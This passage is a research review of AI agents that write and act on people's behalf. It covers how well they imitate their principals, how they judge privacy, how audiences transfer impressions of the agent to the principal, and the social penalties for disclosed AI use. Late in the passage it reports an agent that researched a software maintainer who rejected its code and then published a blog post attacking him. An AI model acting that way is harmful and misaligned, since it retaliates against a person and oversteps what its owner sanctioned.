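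Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5%, largely by copying. Gupta and Ishihara found that, under each of two prompts, around 700 sentences in its reviews exactly matched the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own texts. In one case it reused a reviewer's complaint about convincing Fitbit to add something, replacing "fitbit" with "the developers". People do repeat themselves, and a stranger reading a single review would hardly notice the copying, but a colleague who received the same joke three times would notice.

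Software may detect differences that human readers miss, so human judgments of the imitations also matter. In Guo, Zhu and colleagues' study, seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some imitations above the real reply. The researchers used a small model, with 7 billion parameters, so a leading model might convince the friends more often.

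Wellyanto and colleagues came closer to delegation by testing a system that chatted live as one of the paper's authors. The author's friends and colleagues each talked by text to two hidden participants and had to pick out the real author. They chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the hidden participants were the system and a friend impersonating the author, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and with so few rounds the study could have detected only a large difference. The game also gives players a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions that would give the answer away, so it shows little about whether the system could have handled a conversation about something that mattered to both people.

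The friends in these studies at least had a chance of noticing that something was wrong. Strangers have nothing to compare a message with, so an inaccurate first impression may go uncorrected. The people Luo's agent was screening could not tell that his dating profile did not sound like him, though he could.

When a model fails to imitate a person's writing, it produces its usual style, which has a cultural slant. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write on culturally specific subjects with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and also affected its content. The Indian participants gained less in efficiency than the Americans did. Participants could reject any suggestion, so the effect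 could well be stronger when people delegate to an agent that sends messages they haven't read, though the experiment did not test this.

### Judging what to keep private

An agent that thinks and writes just like its principal could still tell the wrong person something true. Many researchers who study this problem use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to the theory, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its setting, and hiding information is only one way to protect privacy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or in a public post.

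In the simple case of Maya's operation, her agent could appropriately give the details to her surgeon's office, but it should not have given them to Tom. The sender, the subject and the type of information are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms of sharing differ. A blanket rule against mentioning her health would have kept the news from Tom, but it would also have stopped the agent from booking her check-up.

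Contextual integrity describes a community's shared norms, but an agent acts for one person. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how individuals judge what is acceptable to share and whether delegation changes those judgments. They took 60 scenarios from a dataset of messages that break common privacy norms. In one, someone tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a woman who survived violence from a partner.

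For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. The vaguest version of this message says only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most explicit version calls her Emily, names the support centre where she attended a meeting, and mentions her morning jogs in the park and her first therapy session.

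The 169 participants, all in the United States, each considered about ten scenarios. Some imagined being the sender, some the recipient, and some the person the information was about. Some read that the sender would share the information personally, and others that the sender's AI agent would do so automatically. The delegation was imagined, and no agent sent anything. Participants said whether they would be comfortable with each of nine versions of a scenario, and the researchers treated the nine answers as a privacy boundary. In about 13% of the 1,650 boundaries collected, participants were comfortable with none of the versions, and in 15% they were comfortable with all of them. In the other 72% they were comfortable with only some, so an agent that could only share everything or nothing would usually get something wrong.

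Delegation made people more sensitive to names and other identifying details, whether the information was about the sender or someone else. It did not significantly reduce their overall willingness to share or measurably change how they felt about the amount of detail.

The researchers then looked at individual versions of the messages:

- Senders sharing their own information were about 24 percentage points less likely to accept a fully identifiable message if an agent would send it and the message was brief or moderately detailed.
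- Recipients were 28 to 30 points less likely to accept fully identifiable messages about the sender, and 13 to 15 points less likely to accept such messages about a third person.
- Recipients were also 14 to 16 points more likely to accept detailed messages about a third person from an agent, provided that nobody could identify that person.
- Participants who imagined being the third person showed no significant change on any version.

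These findings are hard to apply to self-presentation. Delegation mattered most for identifying details, but Maya's agent can't leave her name out, because it writes from her account and Tom knows whose operation it was. Guo, Xu and colleagues had a similar difficulty in the scenarios where people shared their own information. To make one sender unidentifiable, they wrote the message about people the sender knew, while the fully identifiable version began "Jane here". Some participants may have been bothered more by an agent introducing itself as them than by the exposure.

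An agent also could not easily learn a person's boundaries once and apply them everywhere. Two boundaries set by the same person in different scenarios agreed on 64% of the versions, on average. Boundaries set by two people in the same scenario, role and condition agreed on 59%, not far above the 50% that coin tosses would produce. Age and attitudes to AI did not reliably predict what people would accept. People with a greater need for privacy objected more to identifying details but were not significantly less willing to share overall. Guo, Xu and colleagues conclude that an AI should not decide what to reveal based solely on a user's profile or past sharing.

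### A delegate that shares on purpose

People also reveal private things deliberately, often to become closer to someone. If Maya had wanted Tom as a friend, she might well have told him about the operation. An agent that always withholds private information would make its principal seem discreet and rather cold.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, designed an agent to handle both privacy and self-disclosure. They first surveyed 70 people about delegating everyday tasks across 20 kinds of relationship. Respondents were least willing to use an AI delegate in intimate and personal relationships, where confiding probably matters most, and more willing in social and professional ones.

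The design divides the work among four components, each using a language model. A situation assessor reads the conversation and works out the relationship, what the other person wants, and whether sharing something would serve a social goal. A strategy maker checks the user's rules and common norms, weighs the benefits of disclosure against the risks, and decides how much to reveal and when. A privacy retriever then checks the plan again and fetches only the personal information the plan requires. Finally, a responder writes the message. This separation should offer some protection against manipulation, since the responder cannot reveal information it never received.

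Zhang and colleagues tested delegation in simulated conversations. Their agent spoke without supervision, but it represented invented people and talked to another language model. They compared it with a simpler one, a single model that had all the user's information and instructions to protect privacy. An AI judge gave the new agent 4.52 out of 5 for privacy and the simpler one 4.20, but rated the simpler agent's replies as slightly more appropriate in the same conversations.

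Fifty human raters read five of the conversations. When the other party asked for information it didn't need, they rated the new design 4.11 for appropriateness and the simpler agent 3.35. When the agent was supposed to open up, the scores were almost identical, at 3.90 and 3.92, though the new design's disclosure strategy matched the raters' preferences more often. The design seems to have improved the agent's discretion more than its ability to open up. The users were invented, so none of them could say whether the agent had disclosed something they would have kept private.

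Some later research has tried to find out what individual users want. Guo, Xu and colleagues describe Privi, a 2025 tool that helps people write privacy rules with a language model. Users still found writing the rules difficult, partly because they gave little thought to privacy. Guo, Xu and colleagues also cite Meisenbacher and colleagues, who found that language models could judge how sensitive information was for people on average but struggled with individual differences. Having users review an agent's drafts may not solve the problem either. In another study cited in the Privi paper, people with positive attitudes to AI failed to notice harmful leaks in such drafts.

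### Past behaviour and present wishes

Most tests of prediction and style compare the agent with a record of what the person has already said or written. This is a sensible way to catch a bad imitation, but people do not repeat themselves exactly, as shown by the participants who matched only 79.5% of their own answers. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) argues that a clone should reproduce the range of things a person might say, rather than one course of behaviour. On this view, the best clone would diverge from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself".

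Self-presentation requires more than that, because people often use it to move away from how they have behaved before. Suppose a woman has apologised in nearly every work email for ten years and, since a recent promotion, is trying to stop. Her archive contains thousands of apologies and perhaps a dozen emails without one. Retrieval will mostly find the apologies, and fine-tuning will reinforce the habit. A researcher who compares the agent's emails with her old ones will give it a high score for fidelity, even though it keeps sending her colleagues the apologies she wants to stop making.

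A longer record doesn't necessarily help. When Guo, Zhu and colleagues gave their system more of the volunteer's history, the imitation improved up to about eight years of messages and then levelled off or got slightly worse. They suggest that older messages may no longer reflect how the person writes. Favouring recent messages would help with changes that already show in the record, but the woman was promoted recently and has yet to write most of the emails for her new role. The messages she is proud of also get no special weight, so a late-night reply she regrets may count as much as one she rewrote three times.

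To measure fidelity as a principal would understand it, researchers would have to show people messages written on their behalf to real recipients and ask whether they wanted to send them. Some people would reject accurate imitations of themselves, and others would accept messages they could never have written. In the meantime, the woman can tell her agent to stop apologising. A well-designed agent should give that instruction more weight than ten years of email, though it could hardly have worked it out from the emails.

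## Do audiences judge a person by how the agent behaves?

The woman whose agent keeps apologising can tell it to stop, but her colleagues have already read the apologies. Some may think she lacks confidence, while others may attribute the apologies to her software. Impression transfer happens when an audience applies its opinion of the agent to the principal. The most direct evidence comes from a field study of agents that scheduled meetings. Most experiments on related questions tested assistance rather than delegation.

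### Two scheduling agents at work

In *Artificial Intelligence and Impression Management*, Endacott and Leonardi (2022) studied people who used one of two AI tools to schedule meetings. The study, which is also the second in Endacott's dissertation, concerned delegation because the tools could make decisions about a user's communication and write directly to the user's contacts. Endacott interviewed both the users and people who worked with them (*Framing Use*). Interviews with users alone would have provided only their guesses about what others thought of them.

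The study was inductive. Endacott and Leonardi drew their categories from what they observed instead of testing hypotheses fixed in advance, so the study can show that something happens and suggest when, but not how often. They ended with propositions for later researchers to test.

They found that people formed impressions of a principal through the agent in three ways, which they called confirmation, transference and compartmentalization. Suppose, for example, that Maya's scheduling agent at work answers every request by saying she has nothing free before the 24th and offering a choice of three times.

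Maya's colleague Priya has long thought of her as efficient and hard to pin down. Priya reads the message as typical of Maya and becomes a little surer of her opinion. This is called confirmation. A supplier who has never met Maya finds the message cold and concludes that Maya is cold, which is called transference, or impression transfer. Tom also finds the message cold, but he compartmentalizes by blaming the agent and thinking of Maya as he did before.

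According to Endacott's dissertation, people who did not have a strong relationship with the user sometimes transferred their impression of the agent to the user. This may be because they knew little else about the user. For the supplier, one cold message makes up most of what she knows about Maya.

The conditions for the other two are partly inferred. Confirmation requires an existing opinion and a message that fits it. Compartmentalization seems to require knowing that an agent wrote the message, and is presumably easier for someone like Tom, who has read enough of Maya's messages to notice that she doesn't write like that. So a long relationship protects the principal only if it is a good one. If Priya had always thought Maya self-important, the same message would have confirmed that too. Maya might never have found out, because Priya would have seen nothing odd enough to mention.

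People also seem likely to delegate most in the relationships where others are most likely to judge them by the agent's behaviour. In the survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, respondents were more willing to use an AI delegate in social and professional relationships than in intimate ones. A partner or a sister would probably recognise a strange message as the agent's, while a new client would not. The respondents' preference is still sensible if they worry about hurting people they love.

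Clara Labs, which sells a scheduling agent, warns customers in *The AI Scheduling Assistant who Runs on Your Schedule and Your Rules* that the other person is "forming an impression not just of Clara, but of you". The company has an interest in making customers care about their assistant's manners, so the warning shows only that the idea is familiar in the industry.

### What has changed since the field study

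The fieldwork predates agents built on today's language models. Endacott's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates her doctorate to 2017–2021, and the article appeared in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. *Calendar.help* describes an earlier scheduling assistant of the same name, which Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues built at Microsoft. Users emailed it as they would a human assistant, and it handled common requests by following set workflows, with people in the loop. An assistant like this might annoy someone by offering the wrong day, but it was unlikely to tell them something private, such as news of an operation.

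Newer agents can write about anything, which gives audiences much more to judge, but it is less clear whether audiences are more likely to transfer those judgments to the user. A fluent agent may give less offence, but if it imitates its user well, readers have no hint that software wrote the message. A stilted message with three numbered time slots gives them that hint, which makes it easier to judge the agent separately from the user.

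When an agent writes as "I", the audience may judge the principal directly instead of transferring an opinion from the agent, which is worse for the principal. Someone who deals with Clara, an assistant with its own name, can form an opinion of Clara and then decide whether it applies to the boss. The man who came to collect Matt Robb's keyboard had, as far as he could tell, been writing to Robb. He had no separate opinion of Muse, and he gave the negative rating to Robb. None of the three processes quite covers this case, because they all assume the audience knows it is dealing with an agent.

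### New work for the principal

Endacott and Leonardi identified three practices that users in the field study used to manage their image once the agent was writing for them: interpretation, diplomacy and staging politeness. Endacott's dissertation describes users managing two relationships with the technology, their own and that of the person the agent was writing to.

Interpretation would include a note from Maya explaining to the supplier that the agent has access only to Maya's calendar, had no information that the order was urgent, and was not deliberately putting the supplier off until the 24th. Diplomacy would include calming a client who has received three reminders in a day, or taking over the exchange before he loses patience. Staging politeness recalls Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre. If Maya copies the agent into an email and writes "could you please find us a time,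 thank you", her courtesy makes no difference to the software, but it shows the supplier how she treats whoever works for her.

Users told Endacott in interviews that people often took any use of scheduling technology as rude or impersonal, and that AI tools in particular offended executive assistants who thought automation threatened their jobs. The people she interviewed on the receiving end confirmed that the tools could offend, and some took an AI scheduler as an attempt to create distance or a sign that the meeting was not very important to the user. But some users thought the tools made them look technologically savvy, and said that being early adopters had won them clients who liked new technology.

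The users had worked out what to say to people who might take offence. Some presented the tool as a favour to both sides because it would help them find a time to meet. Others promised to arrange the meeting themselves if the other person disliked the tool. A freelancer might tell an executive assistant that she admired the work assistants do and would hire one if her business were bigger. Endacott recommends these approaches as good practice, and they seem considerate, but she does not report testing whether they worked.

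People who arrange their own meetings never have to write these messages. The users had adopted the software to avoid email, but now had to write emails about it. They probably still saved time, because users of both tools in Endacott's 2024 interview study reported scheduling more efficiently. But writing these emails takes more tact than proposing a meeting time, and users can do it only after noticing that a message from the software was poorly received.

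### AI help makes a message weaker evidence

Compartmentalizing is reasonable if the agent's words reveal little about the person behind them. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea for AI-assisted messages in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. Earlier researchers had repeatedly found that people who send thanks, greetings or apologies seem less warm when readers learn that an AI helped. Readers might take the help as a sign that the sender is cold and calculating, or they might treat the message as weaker evidence of warmth.

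Unpleasant messages, such as boasts, can help distinguish between these explanations. If using AI reflects badly on a person in itself, someone who boasts with its help should seem even colder than someone who boasts unaided. If AI help only makes a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, the boast should count less against them.

Participants, all in the United States, imagined that they and a friend called John belonged to a neighbourhood group. One of them had helped the other plan a fair, and members had then praised or criticised the plan at a meeting. Each participant read a short text from John. Some also saw a label below it stating that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written every message, so the labelled and unlabelled versions of each text differed only in the label.

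In the first experiment, 119 people read either an apology or a message blaming them. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate like that, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, for example, give a score of 0.75, while a score of 0.5 means that the reader thought both equally likely to communicate that way. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, though this change was not statistically significant on its own. The interaction, meaning how much the label's effect depended on the type of message, explained about 15% of the variation in scores.

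In the second experiment, 280 people read one of four kinds of message and rated John's warmth on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 (not significant) |

The drops for thanks and apologies were large, at roughly 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. The interaction explained about 8% of the variation, less than in the first experiment. About half of the reasons participants gave for John's use of AI were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 out of 145 reflected badly on his attitude to other people. But participants rated him as less competent whenever they saw the label, which looks more like a penalty for using AI at all.

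These results count against the idea that AI help always makes a sender seem colder. They are weaker evidence that it makes an unpleasant sender seem nicer, because neither rise was significant. There may have been little coldness to reduce, since even John's unaided boasts and accusations left him near the middle of the scale. The evidence is better that knowing about the AI weakened the effect of what John wrote. The warmest and coldest messages were rated 1.75 points apart without the label but only 0.54 apart with it, so it mattered much less whether he had apologised or blamed the participants.

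In these scenarios, John appeared to have decided to apologise. But an agent can also apologise when its principal doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, and a recipient who understood this should learn even less about the principal from the apology. Khadpe and colleagues did not test that situation, and their participants only imagined receiving the messages.

### How much should one curt message count?

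A stranger knows little about Maya, so the message should affect their opinion of her a lot, but less if the agent wrote it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how these two considerations combine. The numbers here are invented.

Someone receives a curt message from Maya's account and wonders whether she is rude. Before reading it, a stranger would put the probability that she is rude at 0.2, and a friend would put it at 0.02. If Maya wrote the message herself, the chance that it would be curt is 0.6 if she is rude and 0.1 if she is not. If her agent wrote it, those chances are 0.3 and 0.2. They are closer together because the agent's style depends less on what she is like, though a rude person might still be more likely to tell her agent to keep messages short.

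If the stranger thinks Maya wrote the message, the probability that she is rude and sends a curt message is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that she is not rude and sends one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After reading a curt message, the stranger's belief that Maya is rude therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60. If the stranger knows that the agent wrote it, the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.16, and the belief rises only to 0.27.

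| Reader | Belief that Maya is rude, before | After, if Maya wrote it | After, if the agent wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Friend | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The friend who knows about the agent barely changes her mind, which is close to compartmentalization. The stranger still grows a little more suspicious. Some impression transfer is reasonable in this example because curt agents belong to rude people slightly more often. On the measure Khadpe and colleagues used, the curt message would score 0.86 as a sign of rudeness if Maya wrote it and 0.60 if the agent did. Their participants discounted the labelled apology even more, on average treating it as no evidence at all.

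Maya's main problem is with strangers who don't know she uses an agent, because they raise their estimate all the way to 0.60. If Maya is polite, she would write curtly only one time in ten, but her agent does so one time in five. Delegation would double the number of strangers who receive a curt message, and each would judge it as if she had written it.

The model assumes that readers know how agents behave, but the supplier may never have dealt with another one. It also treats the choice to use an agent as uninformative, whereas some of the people Endacott interviewed took that choice as a sign that the meeting mattered little.

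If the agent is curt because of its default style, a stranger learns hardly more from five curt messages than from one. A stranger who counted each message as separate evidence would reach an estimate of 0.65, which is higher than after a single curt message from Maya herself.

Finally, the model leaves out the audience's opinion of the agent. The stranger judges Maya directly from the message, whereas in transference, as Endacott and Leonardi describe it, people form an impression of the agent and carry it over to the person. Someone who finds an agent irritating may become irritated with its owner, even if there is little evidence to justify it.

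### Does the AI take the blame?

Blame might instead pass from the person to the AI, as seemed to happen in an experiment reported in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Hohenstein and Jung explain that Elish first used "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, such as the plant operators at Three Mile Island. Hohenstein and Jung apply the term to an AI that absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on a person.

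The researchers recruited 113 students at an American university, and each student exchanged phone messages with a stranger. The pair made small talk for five minutes, then had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people, of whom the top five would get places on a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script, either agreeing with the student or obstructing any agreement. Half of the students used WhatsApp. The rest used Google Allo, which suggested short "smart replies" that they could tap to send, so the experiment tested assistance rather than full delegation.

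Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome into shares totalling 100%. When the conversation failed, WhatsApp users assigned their partner 83.5% on average, while Allo users assigned their partner 64.0%. Allo users could also assign responsibility to the AI, and their averages imply a share of about 16%. A few large answers raise this figure, which falls to 7.5% without the highest and lowest fifths of the answers. When the conversation succeeded, they assigned the AI almost no responsibility. The partner never sent a smart reply in any of these conversations, so Allo users were blaming the AI for messages it had not helped write.

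The response form may partly explain the difference. WhatsApp users could divide responsibility only between themselves and their partner, and people will usually give a third option a few points. That can't be the whole explanation, because students gave the third option hardly any points after successful conversations. But people look harder for something to blame when a task fails, and WhatsApp users might have blamed the app or the time limit if the form had included those options. The researchers also excluded 15 of the 113 conversations as linguistic outliers.

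Trust in the partner was also higher with Allo than without it after failure (3.04 compared with 1.92). But it was higher after success as well (5.76 compared with 4.80), when there was no blame for the AI to take. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that the cheerful suggestions on the students' own screens put them in a trusting mood. About a quarter of the words in the smart replies expressed positive emotion, compared with under a tenth in the conversations. If their explanation is right, the higher trust has little to do with the AI acting as a scapegoat.

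Khadpe and colleagues see their results as support for the crumple zone, with the drawback that whatever softens an AI-assisted criticism also makes a thank-you note seem less warm. The support is fairly thin, since the AI label produced no reliable gain in warmth for boasts or accusations. Their results also conflict with the higher trust that Hohenstein and Jung found after friendly conversations. Hohenstein and Jung's students, who used Allo, could not tell whether any particular message came from the AI, while Khadpe and colleagues labeled a single message of thanks or apology. Perhaps people enjoy a friendly chat that might involve AI, but think less of a particular thank-you or apology when they know AI was involved.

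Audiences should be less likely to shift blame to the AI under delegation than in either experiment. The researchers had told everyone to install Allo, so nobody would have held the partner responsible for its suggestions. A principal, however, has chosen the agent, given it access and saved time by using it. The supplier may accept that Maya did not write the cold message and still think she should have picked a politer agent. That puts her closer to the operators in Elish's original examples, who took the blame for a system they did not fully control.

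A principal can also try to blame the agent. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent researched Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent then published a "hit piece" on its blog, portraying the rejection as prejudice. Its owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that the agent had acted on its own, which may well be true. In Endacott and Leonardi's terms, this explanation is an attempt at interpretation, but the owner did not rely on it enough to give a name, and anonymity protected the owner's reputation whether or not anyone believed it.

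### When a human agent does the boasting

An agent can damage the principal's image, but human agents can also improve it. Rigoglioso (2006) described three experiments by Stanford business professor Jeffrey Pfeffer and his colleagues. The experiments addressed the problem that people who want a job or a contract need others to know how good they are, but listeners dislike people who praise themselves.

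In the first experiment, students read a transcript of a job interview for a director of student affairs. In one version the candidate answered the questions, and in the other a recruiter whom the candidate had hired gave identical answers. The American Association for Physician Leadership quotes an example in which the candidate or the recruiter says that former colleagues would call the candidate "a natural leader". When the recruiter answered, students found the candidate more likeable and more competent, and recommended a higher salary. They were also more willing to help the candidate after the appointment, even by working in the office without pay.

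In the second experiment, participants played a book editor negotiating an advance with a successful author or the author's agent. They again preferred the author who let an agent talk. In the third, which used video, the advantage remained even when the author appeared on camera with the agent. Participants could see that the two were working together, but they seemed to give little weight to the agent's financial motive.

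Here the audience credited the client with the qualities the agent described, but did not hold the agent's boasting against the client. In the scheduling study, people could attribute an agent's coldness to its user. The difference may arise because boasting offends only when speakers praise themselves. The same words from a recruiter are a recommendation, but a cold message is cold whoever sends it.

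If so, an AI agent could help its principal this way only by speaking as someone else. When an agent writes "I am a natural leader" from Maya's account, Maya is the one boasting. John's boast in the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues was also in the first person, and the AI label did not reliably make him seem warmer. An agent that called Maya a natural leader from its own address would be closer to Pfeffer's recruiter.

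Even then, the praise might not work. Participants may have assumed that a recruiter, though paid, would not take on a hopeless candidate or risk looking foolish in front of an employer. A personal AI agent will represent anyone with a subscription. It could praise millions of people in the same words, and employers would soon stop believing a recruiter who did that.

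## What happens to a person's reputation when others learn that an AI did the talking?

Readers normally take a thoughtful thank-you note as a sign that the sender spent time thinking about them. When they learn that an AI wrote it, the note is less convincing because it took little effort to produce, and they may wonder why the sender didn't bother to write it.

In most experiments on this question, researchers tell the audience that an AI wrote or sent a message, which is called AI-use disclosure. Most also concern assistance rather than delegation. The few researchers who have studied delegation found a reputational penalty too, but not in every case and perhaps not for the same reason.

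### Effort as a sign of care

In signalling theory, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work, a signal is credible when someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to go to the trouble or expense of sending it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) applied this idea to personal writing. If Maya spends half an hour on an apology to Tom, he can take the time as well as the words as evidence that she cares, because she probably wouldn't have spent that long if she didn't.

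Following earlier researchers, Zhu and Molnar call a signal costly when it is hard to fake, can be verified and requires some sacrifice. A handwritten apology meets all three criteria better than a text message does. Generative AI makes any typed message a less costly signal, because anyone can now produce a moving apology in seconds and the reader has no reliable way to find out who wrote it.

Khadpe and colleagues used John's messages to test the idea that AI help makes a message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. But if readers treat effort as a sign of care, skipping the effort is evidence against the sender. Both explanations predict a lukewarm response to an AI-written thank-you note, but the reader could be thinking either "I can't tell how John feels" or "John couldn't be bothered", depending on which explanation is right.

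### Love letters and computer code

Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found much of the second reaction. They ran six studies with 3,935 British participants and preregistered their plans before collecting the data. Participants judged people who had used tools such as ChatGPT for various tasks. Some tasks were practical, such as writing computer code or a daily schedule. Others, which the researchers call socio-relational, included writing love letters, apology notes and wedding vows.

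Using AI often made a worse impression than doing the work oneself, and the effect was much stronger for social tasks. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that this held even when the writing was good. Claessens and colleagues attribute the result to low effort, which participants took to mean that the words were less the sender's own and that the sender cared less about the task. Participants also thought less of the work itself.

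The researchers also looked at whether using AI more sparingly helps. An earlier version of *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* compares using AI as a tool with handing it the whole task, and people who acknowledged the AI with people who did not. An article from the University of Guelph describes the most favourable case, in which someone took ideas and feedback from the AI, copied nothing word for word and was open about using it. Practical tasks attracted far less criticism. For personal messages, however, the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that the penalty remained even when people finished the work themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

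In these studies, "full delegation" means that the AI does all the writing. Hancock and colleagues call this high magnitude, which need not involve high autonomy. Someone who copies wedding vows from ChatGPT, for example, still has to read them out. An agent that apologised to Tom without Maya's knowledge would save her even that effort. The effort explanation therefore implies that people would judge her more harshly, but the studies did not test this.

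Using AI for practical tasks can also harm a person's reputation. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reported research in which people judged workers more harshly on competence, effort and motivation if they used AI, which could affect hiring decisions. A colleague who learns that an AI wrote Maya's project schedule may think she is worse at her job, though they probably won't feel that she cares less about them.

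### How much of the message the AI wrote

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the AI's share of a text from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They tested AI assistance with 261 participants in Japan, who each read four of 18 texts. The texts covered six kinds of writing: persuading, interacting with others, reflecting on oneself, describing, exploring ideas and imagining.

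Participants first rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text an AI had "generated or edited", highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written every text, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random, so the quality of the AI's sentences could not explain the results. The analysis covered 990 before-and-after evaluations.

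The higher the stated percentage, the lower readers rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted further contact. Ratings on most of these measures were worst for what the researchers called "interacting" texts, which were an email to a friend after a long silence, a letter of thanks and a letter of encouragement to a friend in hospital. On seven-point scales, caring and likability ratings fell about half a point more per question for these texts than for descriptive texts, such as an encyclopedia entry, and trustworthiness ratings fell about a third of a point more. Competence ratings fell less than for descriptive texts, presumably because readers don't look for expertise in personal messages.

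Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Of 103 comments about a lack of effort, 77 concerned texts in which the AI's stated share was at least half. Another 82 comments objected to any use of AI in that situation, and 54 of them were about the personal letters or the persuasive texts, which included an apology. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology with an AI share of only 10%. Many readers seem to accept some AI help with a manual or a report and object only when there is a lot of it, but even a little can make an apology seem insincere.

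Some reactions had little to do with the text. In 132 comments, participants complained of a mechanical or unnatural style, even though the same model had also written the sentences they believed were human. When participants were told that AI had written 0% of the report, some thought better of the author, and one praised the intelligence and sincerity of a person who had supposedly written it all alone.

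The size of these shifts is probably exaggerated. Participants who fill in the same questionnaire before and after learning about the AI can easily guess that the researchers expect their answers to change.

### What readers assume when nobody tells them

Zhu and Molnar avoided this problem by giving different people different information. In their first experiment, in November 2024, 647 American adults read an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter from a data analyst or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all four, and the researchers edited them minimally.

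One group of participants read that Alex had written the email word by word. Another read that Alex had generated all of it with AI and changed nothing. A third group read that either was possible, and the last group read nothing about AI, as is the case with most real emails. Alex sent the email in every case, so the AI was only assisting Alex, even when it generated the whole text. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score with an average of zero.

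| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the email | −0.94 |

Participants thought far less of Alex when they knew that AI had done the writing, by about 1.7 standard deviations. But those who were told nothing about AI made no allowance for its possible use, and thought as well of Alex as those who were assured that Alex wrote every word.

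The uncertain group's score gives a rough estimate of how strongly people suspect AI use once someone raises the possibility. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader averages the two informed groups' impressions, weighted by how likely each case seems. If *p* is the reader's probability that AI wrote the email, then 0.13 = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94), which makes *p* about 19%.

Zhu and Molnar call this overly positive, because 46% of the participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. That seems fair for the readers who never considered AI, but it is less clear for the uncertain group, since people who use AI for some messages write others themselves. On average, participants had used it for messages on 2.25 of the past 14 days (16%). A 19% suspicion about a single email is not naive by comparison, although a polished email of more than 200 words is more likely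 than most to come from a chatbot.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 people. It used new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and produced the same pattern. This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in and how accurately the text reflected the sender's feelings. Lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy fully explained the penalty.

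This is the most direct support for the effort explanation. The direction of cause is less certain, because the same people gave all the ratings. Those who already disliked a sender for using AI may therefore have rated the sender's effort lower.

### Why people keep quiet about it

These results give people who use AI a good reason not to mention it. Molnar pointed out to Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate without hurting their reputation, unless they admit how they do it.

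Audiences nevertheless want to know whether an AI wrote a message. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used an AI to help refine it, or had left it entirely to an AI, without oversight. The last version comes close to delegation, although JT had supposedly still sent the email or published the post.

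On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated JT's trustworthiness at about 5.6 when JT wrote unaided and 4.1 when the AI wrote everything. When the AI only helped, the rating fell to 4.8 for the social media post, but for the work email it was 5.4, not reliably different from the rating for unaided writing.

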